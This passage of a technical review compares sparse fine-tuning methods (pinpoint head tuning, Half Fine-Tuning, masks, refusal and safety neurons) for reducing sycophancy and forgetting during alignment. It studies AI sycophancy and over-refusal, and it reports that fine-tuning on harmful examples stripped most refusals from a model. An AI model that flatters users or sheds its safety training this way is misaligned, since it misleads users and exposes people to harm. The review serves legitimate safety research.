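Chen and colleagues then trained the top 32, 64 or 192 heads, depending on the model's size. The training conversations showed an assistant defending correct answers and admitting its mistakes. In the table, "truthfulness" is the share of correct first answers that the model kept after the user objected, and GSM8K tests mathematics.

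| Model | Truthfulness, before | All weights | Top heads | GSM8K, before | All weights | Top heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 23.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
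| Qwen-14B | 43.4 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 42.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

Pinpoint tuning, which trains only a few heads, looks like a clear success for Llama and Mistral. Full training lowered their mathematics scores by 4 to 10 points, while pinpoint tuning barely lowered them and reduced sycophancy at least as much. For Qwen, however, full training lowered the scores by less than a point, and pinpoint tuning did slightly worse on mathematics at every model size.

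Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training made it more robust, but their choice of learning rates is another possible explanation. Full training used a rate of 0.000005 for Llama and Mistral, but a fifth or a tenth of that for Qwen. Qwen still learned the behaviour at the lower rates, with its truthfulness rising to between 81% and 89%. The study didn't test those rates on Llama, where they might shrink the advantage of pinpoint tuning. Pinpoint tuning also ran for about twice as many steps as full training on most models, which may have helped it reduce sycophancy.

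More detailed tests on Llama-2-13B compare training only the top heads with other restrictions. "First answers" is the share of questions the model answered correctly before the user objected.

| What changed | Truthfulness | First answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 | 49.0 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 84.1 | 34.3 | 25.3 |
| Top 64 heads | 86.7 | 47.0 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 74.1 | 49.5 | not reported |
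| LoRA | 79.7 | not reported | 37.9 |
| LoRA in the top 64 heads | 86.2 | not reported | 36.9 |

Full training made the model's initial answers less accurate. The truthfulness measure doesn't show this because it includes only questions that the model initially got right.

Training randomly chosen heads, averaged over five draws, produced 81% of the truthfulness gain from training the top heads and kept slightly more first answers. Ranking the heads therefore helped the model learn the new behaviour but did not help it keep old skills. Ordinary LoRA preserved mathematical ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning. Adding the single most influential feed-forward part to the 64 heads lowered first-answer accuracy from 47.0 to 43.6, which gives some support for leaving those parts frozen.

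The researchers also randomly discarded 98.7% of the fully trained model's weight changes and scaled up the rest. The resulting model had almost the same truthfulness (84.3) and damage to mathematics (26.9). Changing only a few weights evidently doesn't protect old skills if the changes come from a full training run.

Neither method transferred well to a different kind of sycophancy. On questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the starting model's answers matched the user's stated opinion 83.5% of the time. Pinpoint tuning lowered this to 81.3% and full training to 80.7%.

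### A repeat with two prompt formats

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) repeated pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own reinforcement learning method. They used LoRA to train only 32 of the 576 attention heads in SmolLM3-3B. They measured sycophancy as the share of true-or-false questions on which the model's answer changed when the user stated an opinion.

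They tested two prompts. One asked only for an answer, as in training, and the other also asked the model to estimate what percentage of people would answer "true". For comparison, they trained LoRA in all the attention heads on the same 1,600 examples. "Accuracy" in the table is measured on questions that don't include a user's opinion.

| Heads trained | Changed answers, training prompt | Accuracy | Changed answers, other prompt | Accuracy |
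|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 97% | 26.6% | 91% |
| 32 of 576 | 3% | 99% | 19% | 76% |
| All | 1% | 98% | 2% | 97% |

With the prompt used in training, pinpoint tuning worked very well. With the other prompt, the drop in sycophancy was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.10), and accuracy fell by 15 points even when no user was pushing for an answer. Training all the heads worked with both prompts. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that the few trained heads learned something tied to one instruction format.

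This is evidence against concentrating training in a few heads, but not against freezing the feed-forward parts, since both runs froze them. The evidence is limited because the study used only 100 test questions and one run per method, and pinpoint tuning had twice the learning rate of the comparison. The study also included no general tests like those in the original work.

### Choosing heads by how much they change

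Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, present a cheaper way to choose heads, called P2D. It briefly trains the whole model on 100 examples for 20 steps and looks for the heads whose weights changed most. For each head, it combines the query, key and value matrices into one:

C = W_q W_k^T W_v

It turns the entries of C into a probability distribution, measures how far that distribution moved during the trial, and selects the top 10% of heads, which is 79 of 784 in Qwen2.5-7B. This selects heads by how their weights change, while path patching is used to find the heads that cause a behaviour. About 91% of the selected heads were the same across random seeds.

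P2D also uses these heads to select training examples, but the researchers tested the heads separately from this selection by training on complete datasets. The table averages the scores of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions.

| What they trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 |
| All weights | 54.7 |
| LoRA | 54.3 |
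| Random 10% of heads | 46.6 |
| P2D's 10% of heads | 56.2 |

The choice of heads mattered more here than it did for sycophancy. Training random heads achieved about 65% of the gain from full training, while training P2D's heads slightly exceeded the full gain. However, these tasks measure adaptation to a particular kind of work, not values or safety. The selected heads also differed between tasks, so a set chosen for mathematics may not suit alignment.

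In an experiment closer to alignment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tenth of UltraChat, a set of general conversations, and then tested its knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 74.2 to 67.5 with P2D, 63.1 with LoRA and 56.3 with full training. The results don't include how well each model learned to hold a conversation, so the P2D model may have forgotten less because it learned less. The 18-point loss from full training is also far larger than the loss from full SFT in the other studies that measured MMLU, which suggests that the settings for the full run were unusually damaging.

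## Training a sparse set of weights chosen at random or by score

A mask can also select individual weights throughout the model instead of whole layers or heads. Training a random half of the weights preserved more factual recall than full SFT in several Llama and Qwen models. When the mask is small, choosing weights by score helps the model learn more at a given learning rate than choosing them at random, but there is much less evidence that it protects old skills better.

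### Five selection rules

Each rule gives weight i a score s_i and selects the weights with the highest scores for training. Below, g_i is the gradient of the new training loss with respect to weight i, computed on one example or one batch.

- **Random choice:** s_i is a random number, which costs nothing to compute.
- **Gradient magnitude:** s_i = |average of g_i|. This takes one pass over a sample of the new data.
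- **Fisher information:** s_i = average of g_i². This takes a similar pass, but with a separate gradient for each example.
- **Momentum:** s_i = |m_i|, where every training step replaces m_i with β m_i + (1 − β) g_i. Adam already stores this running average, so the only extra cost is ranking the weights at each step.
- **Change in a trial run:** s_i = |w_i after the trial − w_i before it|. The trial can last from a single step to a full epoch, and training then restarts from the original weights.

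The rules can pick different weights even in a tiny problem. Suppose we can train two of five weights and have the gradients for four examples. In a trial run with Adam, each weight moves roughly in proportion to its average gradient divided by the gradient's typical size. The last column shows this ratio.

| Weight | Gradients | Size of average | Average square | Movement in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
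| 1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, −3, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.22 |

Gradient magnitude selects weights 2 and 3, Fisher information selects 1 and 3, and the trial run selects 2 and 4. One of the weights Fisher information selects has gradients that cancel out, so a small change to it wouldn't lower the average loss. Weight 4, which only the trial run selects, has a small but steady gradient.

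All of these scores come from the new data, so unlike Fisher information computed on old data, they don't measure how much the old skills depend on each weight.

Training a scattered set of weights saves less computation than the size of the set suggests because, as *Super-Tuning* (2026) points out, training still has to run forward and backward through the frozen model. It mainly saves memory. Adam stores two extra numbers for each trained weight. In 32-bit format, these take up about 64 gigabytes when training all of Llama 3 8B, and about 0.6 gigabytes when training 1% of it.

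### Resetting half of Llama 2-Chat

Half Fine-Tuning began with an experiment that involved no training. Hui and colleagues took Llama 2-Chat 7B, Meta's aligned model, and reset half the weights in its layers to their values in the original Llama 2 7B. In every layer, they reset two of the four attention matrices, chosen at random. They also reset two of the three feed-forward matrices in half the layers and one in the rest. The input and output tables kept their values from the chat model.

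They measured factual recall with NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, three sets of questions that a model must answer from memory. "General abilities" is the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages, truthfulness and programming.

| Model | General abilities | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 37.6 | 5.7 |
| Half reset | 36.2 | 13.7 |

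The reset recovered 47% of the chat model's lost recall and kept 56% of its gain in general abilities. Restoring old weights therefore brought back much of the lost recall without any retraining.

Some of the knowledge that seems to be missing may still be in the model, because the recall tests count an answer only if it exactly matches a listed one. A chat model that replies in a full sentence can be marked wrong even when its reply contains the right answer. The scores of the untrained models also suggest that phrasing matters. Llama 2 13B scored 15.7 on recall, well below the 7B model, although it scored 10.6 points higher on MMLU.

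Hui and colleagues report that choosing matrices within each layer worked better than resetting every other layer, with recall of 13.7 against 12.4. But the three scores they list for resetting every other layer average 14.1, so this experiment doesn't show which method is better.

### Freezing a random half during SFT

Half Fine-Tuning chooses matrices in the same way but freezes them before training starts. The same matrices stay frozen for a whole round of training, and each new round uses a new selection. Hui and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 models on Tülu V2, a large mixture of instructions and answers. For comparison, they also trained every weight and then reset half of them.

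| Model and SFT method | General abilities | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| 7B, all weights | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| 7B, all weights, then half reset | 40.4 | 16.0 |
| 7B, random half | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| 13B, before training | 45.0 | 15.7 |
| 13B, all weights | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| 13B, all weights, then half reset | 49.2 | 6.9 |
| 13B, random half | 50.1 | 7.8 |

Freezing half of the 7B model recovered 41% of the recall that full training lost, and freezing half of the 13B model recovered 27%. General abilities improved as well. Across five random masks on the 7B model, recall ranged only from 17.8 to 18.3, so the result depends little on which random mask is used.

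Freezing half also helped newer models, raising the TriviaQA score after SFT from 52.7 to 59.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.0 to 57.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method freezes whole matrices, so the software can skip some of the work for them, which cut training time for Llama 2 7B by 31.5%.

These results conflict with the local model's prediction that, at equal alignment, a random mask should preserve no more than full training does. But alignment may not have been equal. On AlpacaEval 2, the half-trained 7B model scored lower than the fully trained one (5.59 against 6.96), while the half-trained 13B model scored higher (10.43 against 8.32).

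Hui and colleagues tested the other obvious explanation, that freezing weights simply acts like a lower learning rate. When they halved the rate for full training of the 7B model, recall was 13.7, even lower than before, and general abilities were 40.4. This is evidence that freezing did something different from slowing training down. But they tried only one other rate, and Joshi and colleagues' results show that a better-chosen setting can change forgetting a lot.

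Freezing more of the model didn't always help. When Hui and colleagues also froze the input and output tables, recall fell from 18.1 to 13.7, lower than with full training. They suggest that these tables are closely tied to factual knowledge and have to adapt with the rest of the model. LoRA preserved far more recall than Half Fine-Tuning, averaging 22.2, but raised general abilities only to 38.0.

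### DPO depends on the starting model

Hui and colleagues then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. In their main comparison, both the full run and the half run started from the model whose SFT had trained every weight, so the recall score of 12.5 after half DPO comes from a model that had half its weights frozen only during DPO. In a separate experiment, they froze half the weights during both SFT and DPO. The last row below averages their scores on the individual tests in that experiment.

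| SFT of Llama 2 7B | DPO | General abilities | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | None | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| All weights | All weights | 41.9 | 10.7 |
| All weights | Random half | 41.7 | 12.5 |
| Random half | None | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| Random half | Random half | 42.1 | 9.1 |

From the same starting model, full DPO lowered recall by 4.0 points and half DPO by 2.2. But half DPO also aligned the model less, raising its AlpacaEval score from 6.96 to 9.07, compared with 10.68 for full DPO. With freezing, the model therefore got 57% of the gain in score and 55% of the loss in recall. Stopping full DPO partway might have given a similar trade-off.

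Freezing half the weights in both stages was worse for recall than freezing none in either. DPO halved the model's recall score from 18.1. If DPO used a new random mask, as the method prescribes for each round, about three quarters of the weights in the layers changed in at least one stage, but that doesn't explain why the model forgot more than a model with every weight trained in both stages.

The 13B results are more favourable to half training. Half training in both stages gave a recall score of 3.3 and a general abilities score of 49.6, compared with 2.3 and 47.4 for full training in both. The difference in recall means little because both scores are so close to zero.

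### Choosing weights by a trial run

*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes how the trial-run rule was used in 2022 to adapt BERT to new languages. Panda, Isik and colleagues applied the rule to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (2024). They trained every weight for one epoch, selected the 10% that had changed most, reset the model and trained only the selected weights.

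After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval with the mask, the same as with full training and higher than the 15.3 it scored with LoRA. With a 1% mask, it scored only 13.1. Choosing the 1% in two stages, where the second trial trained only the 10% of weights chosen in the first, raised the score to 17.4.

Panda and colleagues also tested whether a model could still follow instructions after later training on another task. For the second task, they usually chose a mask that avoided the weights trained for the first. To choose this mask, they ran a trial with the first set frozen and selected the remaining weights that changed most. The table shows Mistral's scores on AlpacaEval and the new task after the second round of training.

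| Later task | Instructions, all weights | Instructions, masks | New task, all weights | New task, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 15.2 | 17.8 | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.2 | 16.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Math, science and database queries | 0.5 | 15.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The masked models learned the new tasks about as well, so they didn't keep the old behaviour just by learning less. Masking only the first stage helped a lot. On the mixed task in the last row, a model with a masked first stage and a full second stage still scored 11.5 on instructions.

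Panda and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned model on 100 harmful examples. Its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 93.1% to 19.1% when every weight could change in both stages, but only to 63.4% when each stage trained only the weights in its own mask. The second mask came from mathematics training, which may have made harmful behaviour harder for the model to learn. This resistance is useful to a company that controls fine-tuning of its models, but Panda and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can unfreeze them and remove the safety training.

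All of these tests measure whether alignment survives later training, but none measures the alignment tax. They also don't compare the second-stage masks with random masks of the same size, so the protection could come from training few weights, keeping the two sets of weights separate, or choosing the weights well.

### Choosing weights by momentum

Gradient-mask tuning updates only the weights with the largest gradients. *MoFO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ranks weights by momentum instead, because momentum averages gradients over recent batches and so is less noisy. At each step, the method computes Adam's usual update but applies it only to the weights with the largest momentum in each matrix, typically the top 5% to 15%. Because the selection changes from step to step, a much larger share of the weights can change over a whole run. The method adds 4% to 5% to training time.

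One study trained Llama 2 7B on 39,500 math problems and compared four rules for choosing which 10% of the weights to update at each step. "Retained ability" is the average score on tests of common sense, knowledge and programming.

| Update rule | Math | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7 | 43.9 |
| All weights | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Random | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| Largest gradient | 40.2 | 45.2 |
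| Largest momentum relative to gradient size | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| Largest momentum | 45.4 | 45.5 |

Every restricted rule, including the random one, preserved the old skills. The rules differed much more in how well the model learned mathematics, where choosing weights by momentum beat choosing them at random by more than 10 points. Scoring therefore improved the trade-off mainly by helping the model learn more.

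The random rule was at a disadvantage because all the rules used the same learning rate. If each step updates a new random tenth of the weights, each weight moves about a tenth as often, so the run resembles full training at a tenth of the learning rate. A higher rate could have narrowed the gap. In a separate comparison, Half Fine-Tuning, which trains a random half of the weights, nearly matched training only 15% of them selected by momentum. It scored 47.5 on math and 43.8 on retained ability, against 47.7 and 44.3 for momentum selection.

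Momentum selection had a clearer advantage when TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, learned eight tasks in sequence. With momentum selection, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 10.1 for Half Fine-Tuning and 10.3 for full training. Replaying some old data raised these scores by 4.7 points.

Chen and colleagues offer a small example of how updating fewer weights could reduce forgetting. Two weights start at zero, and the losses on the new and old tasks are

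new loss = (θ₁ − 1)² (θ₂ − 1)², old loss = ½ (θ₁² + θ₂²)

Setting either weight to 1 solves the new task. Full training moves both weights to 1, which raises the old loss to 1. Momentum selection moves only one weight, so the old loss rises to 0.5.

In the local model from earlier, by contrast, the contributions of the weights add up. If the new loss were (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², full training would move each weight to 0.5 and give an old loss of 0.25, while training only one weight would again give an old loss of 0.5. Whether freezing helps can therefore depend on whether the weights provide alternative solutions or contribute to the same one.

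The first case might explain why training a random half of the weights preserved more recall in Hui and colleagues' experiments, while lowering the learning rate did not. Freezing either weight at random also gives an old loss of 0.5, while training both more slowly still gives a final old loss of 1. But the advantage appears only late in training. If training stops once the new loss has fallen by 90%, the old loss is about 0.19 when both weights move and 0.23 when only one does. Nobody has shown that alignment of a real model resembles this example, and Chen and colleagues leave preference training to later work.

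### Freezing what reinforcement learning changed

A mask can also protect the result of an earlier training stage. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, alternate reinforcement learning with SFT. After each round of reinforcement learning, they update an importance score:

new importance = α × old importance + (1 − α) × size of the latest change

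The method freezes the highest-scoring parameters during the next round of SFT, then unfreezes them before reinforcement learning resumes. It sets the old importance to zero for any parameter that was not in the previous selection, so the score favours parameters that reinforcement learning keeps changing.

The method assumes that SFT can lose more of its update than reinforcement learning can without hurting accuracy. To test this, Yuan and colleagues discarded a random half of the gradients at every step. Average accuracy on six reasoning tests fell by 0.7 points for SFT and 4.23 for reinforcement learning. Discarding half of the weight changes after training had a similar effect, lowering accuracy from 29.3 to 28.4 for SFT and from 35.5 to 29.9 for reinforcement learning.

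The first test partly measures training speed. Under Adam, randomly dropping half of the gradients makes a typical step about 30% smaller, and the reinforcement learning run was still catching up after 110 steps. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may have left reinforcement learning less able to tolerate smaller steps. The second test doesn't have this problem. SFT also made much larger changes in every layer, which supports the idea that it could overwrite what reinforcement learning had learned.

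The complete method also selects difficult questions for SFT and trains only on the tokens the model predicts with the least confidence. Its main result, better reasoning with far less training data, therefore reflects all three parts, not just freezing.

### Random masks with a higher learning rate

Panda and colleagues found that a random mask performed 20% worse than theirs on instruction following, and a mask based on only 1% of the data performed 10% worse. But throughout, they used the learning rate chosen for full training, and a random mask may need a much higher one.

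Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, searched for a suitable learning rate for each mask size. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and on sorting lists of names. Training a random 1% of the weights matched or beat training all of them, and nearly all of the 20 masks they drew for each model succeeded. The masks overlapped only as much as chance predicts (a Jaccard index of about 0.005), so no particular set of weights was necessary.

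Performance held up when as little as 0.05% of the weights were trained, but fell sharply at 0.01%. At 1%, random masks also beat training only the first or last layer. However, training collapsed more often with masks than without them. Adewuyi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xu and Zhang in which random masks with 0.001% of the weights worked for SFT on language tasks.

The learning rates fit the local model, in which the weights in a smaller random mask must move proportionally further. When Adewuyi and colleagues trained only 1% of the weights, they needed a learning rate 100 times higher than for full training, and with 0.1% they needed one 1,000 times higher.

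Their explanation is that the model's outputs are sensitive to only a few directions of change, about 44 in the smaller model by their estimate. If each direction involves many weights, a random set of weights can reproduce the useful part of almost any update. This could explain why many masks work, but not why performance in the smaller model broke down at about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

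Scored masks beat random ones in the comparisons that used a single learning rate, but random masks matched full training when researchers tuned the rate. A fair test would tune the rate separately for each kind of mask, and none of these experiments does that. It would also measure the loss of old skills, because in the local model a random 1% mask does 100 times as much damage to them as full training does at equal alignment. Adewuyi and colleagues tested only mathematics and sorting, so their success with high learning rates doesn't show that random masks avoid forgetting.

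## Training only the neurons found to carry refusal or sycophancy

A mask can also target a single behaviour. Some researchers look for the neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests or agree too readily with its users, then train only those. Others train units that seem to do nothing useful, so that alignment has less to overwrite. Training refusal neurons teaches refusal better than training random ones, but so far it hasn't preserved general abilities any better. It is unclear whether any neurons are specific to refusal.

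### Searching for neurons that are enough for refusal

Models refuse some harmful requests even before alignment training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, look for the part of the model that produces these refusals, which they call a refusal circuit. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment (SCA), then confines alignment training to that circuit. The circuit consists of single rows of the gate, up and down matrices. They call each row a neuron, and Llama 3 8B has about 1.05 million of them. The method has four steps:

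1. Give every row a score q, and switch the row on if σ(q) is above 0.5. At first, all rows are on.
2. Freeze the weights and train only the scores, using harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss falls when the selected rows can produce the refusals with all other rows switched off, when refusal depends on the selected rows and not on the rest, and when the selection is small.
3. Keep the rows with the highest scores, which hold less than 1% of the model's weights.
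4. Run SFT or DPO with LoRA on the feed-forward matrices, but let only the selected rows change.

An on-off switch has no useful gradient. In step 2, the program therefore computes the model's output with each switch at 0 or 1, but calculates the gradient as if the switch had the value σ(q). In step 4, the new weights are

W_new = W + M A B

where A and B are LoRA's two thin matrices and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each selected row and a 0 for every other row. Attention stays frozen.

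The searches Yu and colleagues describe used only 100 training prompts and 50 updates. In a small test, all three of their models refused every harmful request when attention was intact and only the selected feed-forward rows were switched on. The test included only harmful requests, so a circuit that refuses everything would also have passed.

### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues compared SCA with ordinary LoRA in all the matrices and with LoRA confined to random rows, using the same number of rows per matrix as SCA. The table shows what percentage of 159 harmful HarmBench requests each model answered and what percentage of 250 harmless XSTest requests it refused. Before training, Llama answered 50.3% of the harmful requests, Qwen 34.0% and Mistral 39.6%.

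| Model and training | Harmful answered, LoRA | Random rows | SCA | Harmless refused, LoRA | Random rows | SCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
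| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

On average over HarmBench and a second test, models trained with SCA answered 63% fewer harmful requests than those trained with ordinary LoRA. They also refused 58% fewer harmless ones. The results varied a lot, and LoRA did at least as well as SCA on HarmBench in three of the six comparisons.

SCA kept mistaken refusals low, but after SFT it also left all three models answering more of XSTest's 200 harmful requests than LoRA did. These requests are worded to resemble the harmless ones. For Llama, SFT with SCA lowered the share answered from 64.5% to 62.0%, while SFT with LoRA lowered it to 50.5%. After DPO, SCA did better than LoRA on these requests for Llama and Mistral. In the SFT runs, SCA may have refused fewer harmless requests partly because it refused fewer borderline requests of any kind.

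Yu and colleagues report that SCA retained 99.58% of the original models' scores, averaged over GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag. By the same calculation, however, ordinary LoRA retained 99.55% and random rows retained 99.39%. The methods differed more on mathematics, where the average changes in GSM8K score were:

| Training | LoRA | Random rows | SCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −3.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| DPO | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

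SCA preserved mathematical ability better than LoRA after SFT but worse after DPO, and training random rows did about as well as SCA in both cases. The SFT comparison also depends on the training settings. Every method used 16 epochs of training on refusals at a learning rate of 0.0001, and LoRA might have lost less of this ability with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate.

### Many possible refusal circuits

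When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch at one training checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, they found different circuits. Each could produce refusals by itself, but their average Jaccard overlap was only 0.26. This is far above the overlap of about 0.005 expected between two random sets of 1% of the rows, though chance overlap would be somewhat higher if the searches tend to select rows from the same matrices. At an overlap of 0.26, two circuits of equal size share only about 41% of their rows, so most of the rows in any one circuit are replaceable.

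Yu and colleagues suggest that this redundancy helps explain the alignment tax. In their account, ordinary training shifts refusal from one set of rows to another and disturbs weights that other skills need. They found that the refusal circuit changed gradually during ordinary SFT. When each search started from the circuit at the previous checkpoint, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints. But this doesn't show that the changes damage other skills.

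If a model learns refusal when only one circuit's rows are trained, those rows are enough to learn it, but refusal may not be located there, because training another circuit might work just as well.

The random control tests whether the choice of rows matters, and at these settings it clearly does. In runs with four training seeds per method, Llama answered an average of 5.5% of HarmBench requests with SCA and 20.3% with random rows. The figures were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral. Even in the worst SCA run, Llama answered a smaller share of requests (8.8%) than in the best of 18 random runs (11.3%).

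One possible reason is that the selected rows learn faster. The search selects rows that strongly affect the refusal loss, so they probably have a high a_i in the local model and need to move less. Adewuyi and colleagues found that small random masks can need a much higher learning rate, but here the random rows had the same rate as SCA. The random control also can't show whether a second circuit would do as well as the first, because the repeated runs differed only in their training seed.

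The control gives little support to the idea that the alignment tax comes from updates outside the refusal circuit. If it did, training random rows should have harmed other skills more than SCA did, but on average it did barely more harm. The models trained on random rows usually learned less refusal, which makes them look better at retaining other skills. The exception is DPO on Qwen, where the model answered no HarmBench requests under any method. There, the model trained on random rows scored slightly higher on mathematics than the SCA model (82.9 against 81.7) and refused less than half as many harmless requests.

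### Safety-neuron tuning

An earlier method, SN-Tune, also trains less than 1% of the weights but chooses them differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, count each row or column of any weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. For a request x, they measure a neuron's importance by how much its layer's output h changes without it:

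importance = ‖h_without(x) − h(x)‖

A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold for every harmful request in a set. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of these neurons were in the attention modules, which SCA doesn't search.

This rule doesn't measure refusal, so a neuron needed to process any English sentence could also pass the threshold. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a later version of the study that patched safety neurons, reports that neurons found this way were not effective in its causal test.

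SN-Tune made models much safer with very little training. Zhao and colleagues trained on 50 refusals for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000001. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 65.5% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 100% to 13.5% for the base model. MMLU scores rose from 65.2 to 67.3 for the instruct model and fell from 70.1 to 69.6 for the base model. The main comparison was with a different defence, not with training every weight on the same 50 refusals, so the short run and low learning rate might have preserved general ability even without limiting training to selected neurons.

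Longer training did severe damage even though about 99.5% of the weights were frozen. After ten epochs, the general score of Llama 2 7B fell from 29.8 to zero. After five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0000001, it was 3.2. The size of the update doesn't easily explain the five-epoch result, because that run should have moved the weights only about half as far as the successful run, which trained for one epoch at ten times the learning rate.

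This sensitivity makes SN-Tune's poor results in the SCA study hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues ran SN-Tune for 16 epochs at 100 times the original learning rate, on far more data. Llama-3-8B then refused 86.4% of harmless requests and lost 18.8 points on GSM8K. SCA evidently works better under this much training, but the experiment doesn't compare SCA with SN-Tune as Zhao and colleagues designed it.

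Changing the training data may also reduce mistaken refusals. *NeST* (2026) trains groups of safety neurons on both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

### Training the units that seem redundant

Li and Kim (2024) propose the opposite strategy in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They argue that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety alignment only has to teach it whether to fulfill or refuse a request, along with a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple decision should need few units.

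To classify the units in attention and the feed-forward parts, they measure how much each unit's activity varies across sample texts:

importance of unit j = variance of its activity × ‖w_j‖²

Here w_j is the column of weights through which the unit affects the next output. They calculate the score once on general tasks, giving I_U, and once on safety data, giving I_S. They then rank the units by these scores and set the size of each class by testing how much general ability and safety depend on the units in it.

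| Class | How they choose it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Highest I_S − I_U | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility-critical | Lowest I_S − I_U | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Redundant | Lowest I_S + I_U | 14.8% | 6.6% |
| Complex | All the rest | 70.6% | 85.2% |

By this measure, most units serve both safety and general ability. Li and Kim also compared Llama 2 7B before and after Meta's alignment training, and found that about 81% of the redundant units stayed redundant. They therefore suggest using the redundant units as an "alignment budget".

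To test this, they trained only the 20% of units judged redundant in the original Llama-7B. They used Alpaca, a dataset that teaches general instruction following, not refusal. They trained these units for twice as many epochs as in full training, so that the final training loss was at least as low.

| Test | Before training | All weights | Redundant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | 1.32 | 2.83 | 3.50 |
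| MT-Bench, second turn | 1.02 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| GSM8K | 9.2 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| MMLU | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.7 |
| Average of eight general tests | 57.7 | 60.0 | 59.7 |

Training only the redundant units scored at least as well as full training on conversation and better on mathematics. But full training had caused almost no alignment tax. Its only loss was 0.44 points on GSM8K, or about six questions, and it raised MMLU by 5.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the restricted run. There was also no run that trained a random 20% of units, so the result may not be due to how the units were classified. Li and Kim expect the finding to hold for safety alignment too, but this experiment doesn't test that.

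Each strategy uses only one term of the local model's ratio a_i²/h_i. SCA searches for rows that strongly affect refusal (high a_i), but those rows may also matter for other skills. Li and Kim look for units that matter little for other skills (low h_i). These units may have to change a lot before they affect the model's behaviour, which is consistent with the need for twice as many epochs. The experiments used different models and different kinds of alignment, so they don't show which strategy is better.

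Researchers have also tried freezing safety neurons while a model learns something else, but this has often failed to preserve safety.

### Neurons that predict sycophancy

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, applied neuron selection to sycophancy in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights:

1. They ran the models on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, processed the input to the feed-forward part of several layers.
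2. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these features whether an answer was sycophantic.
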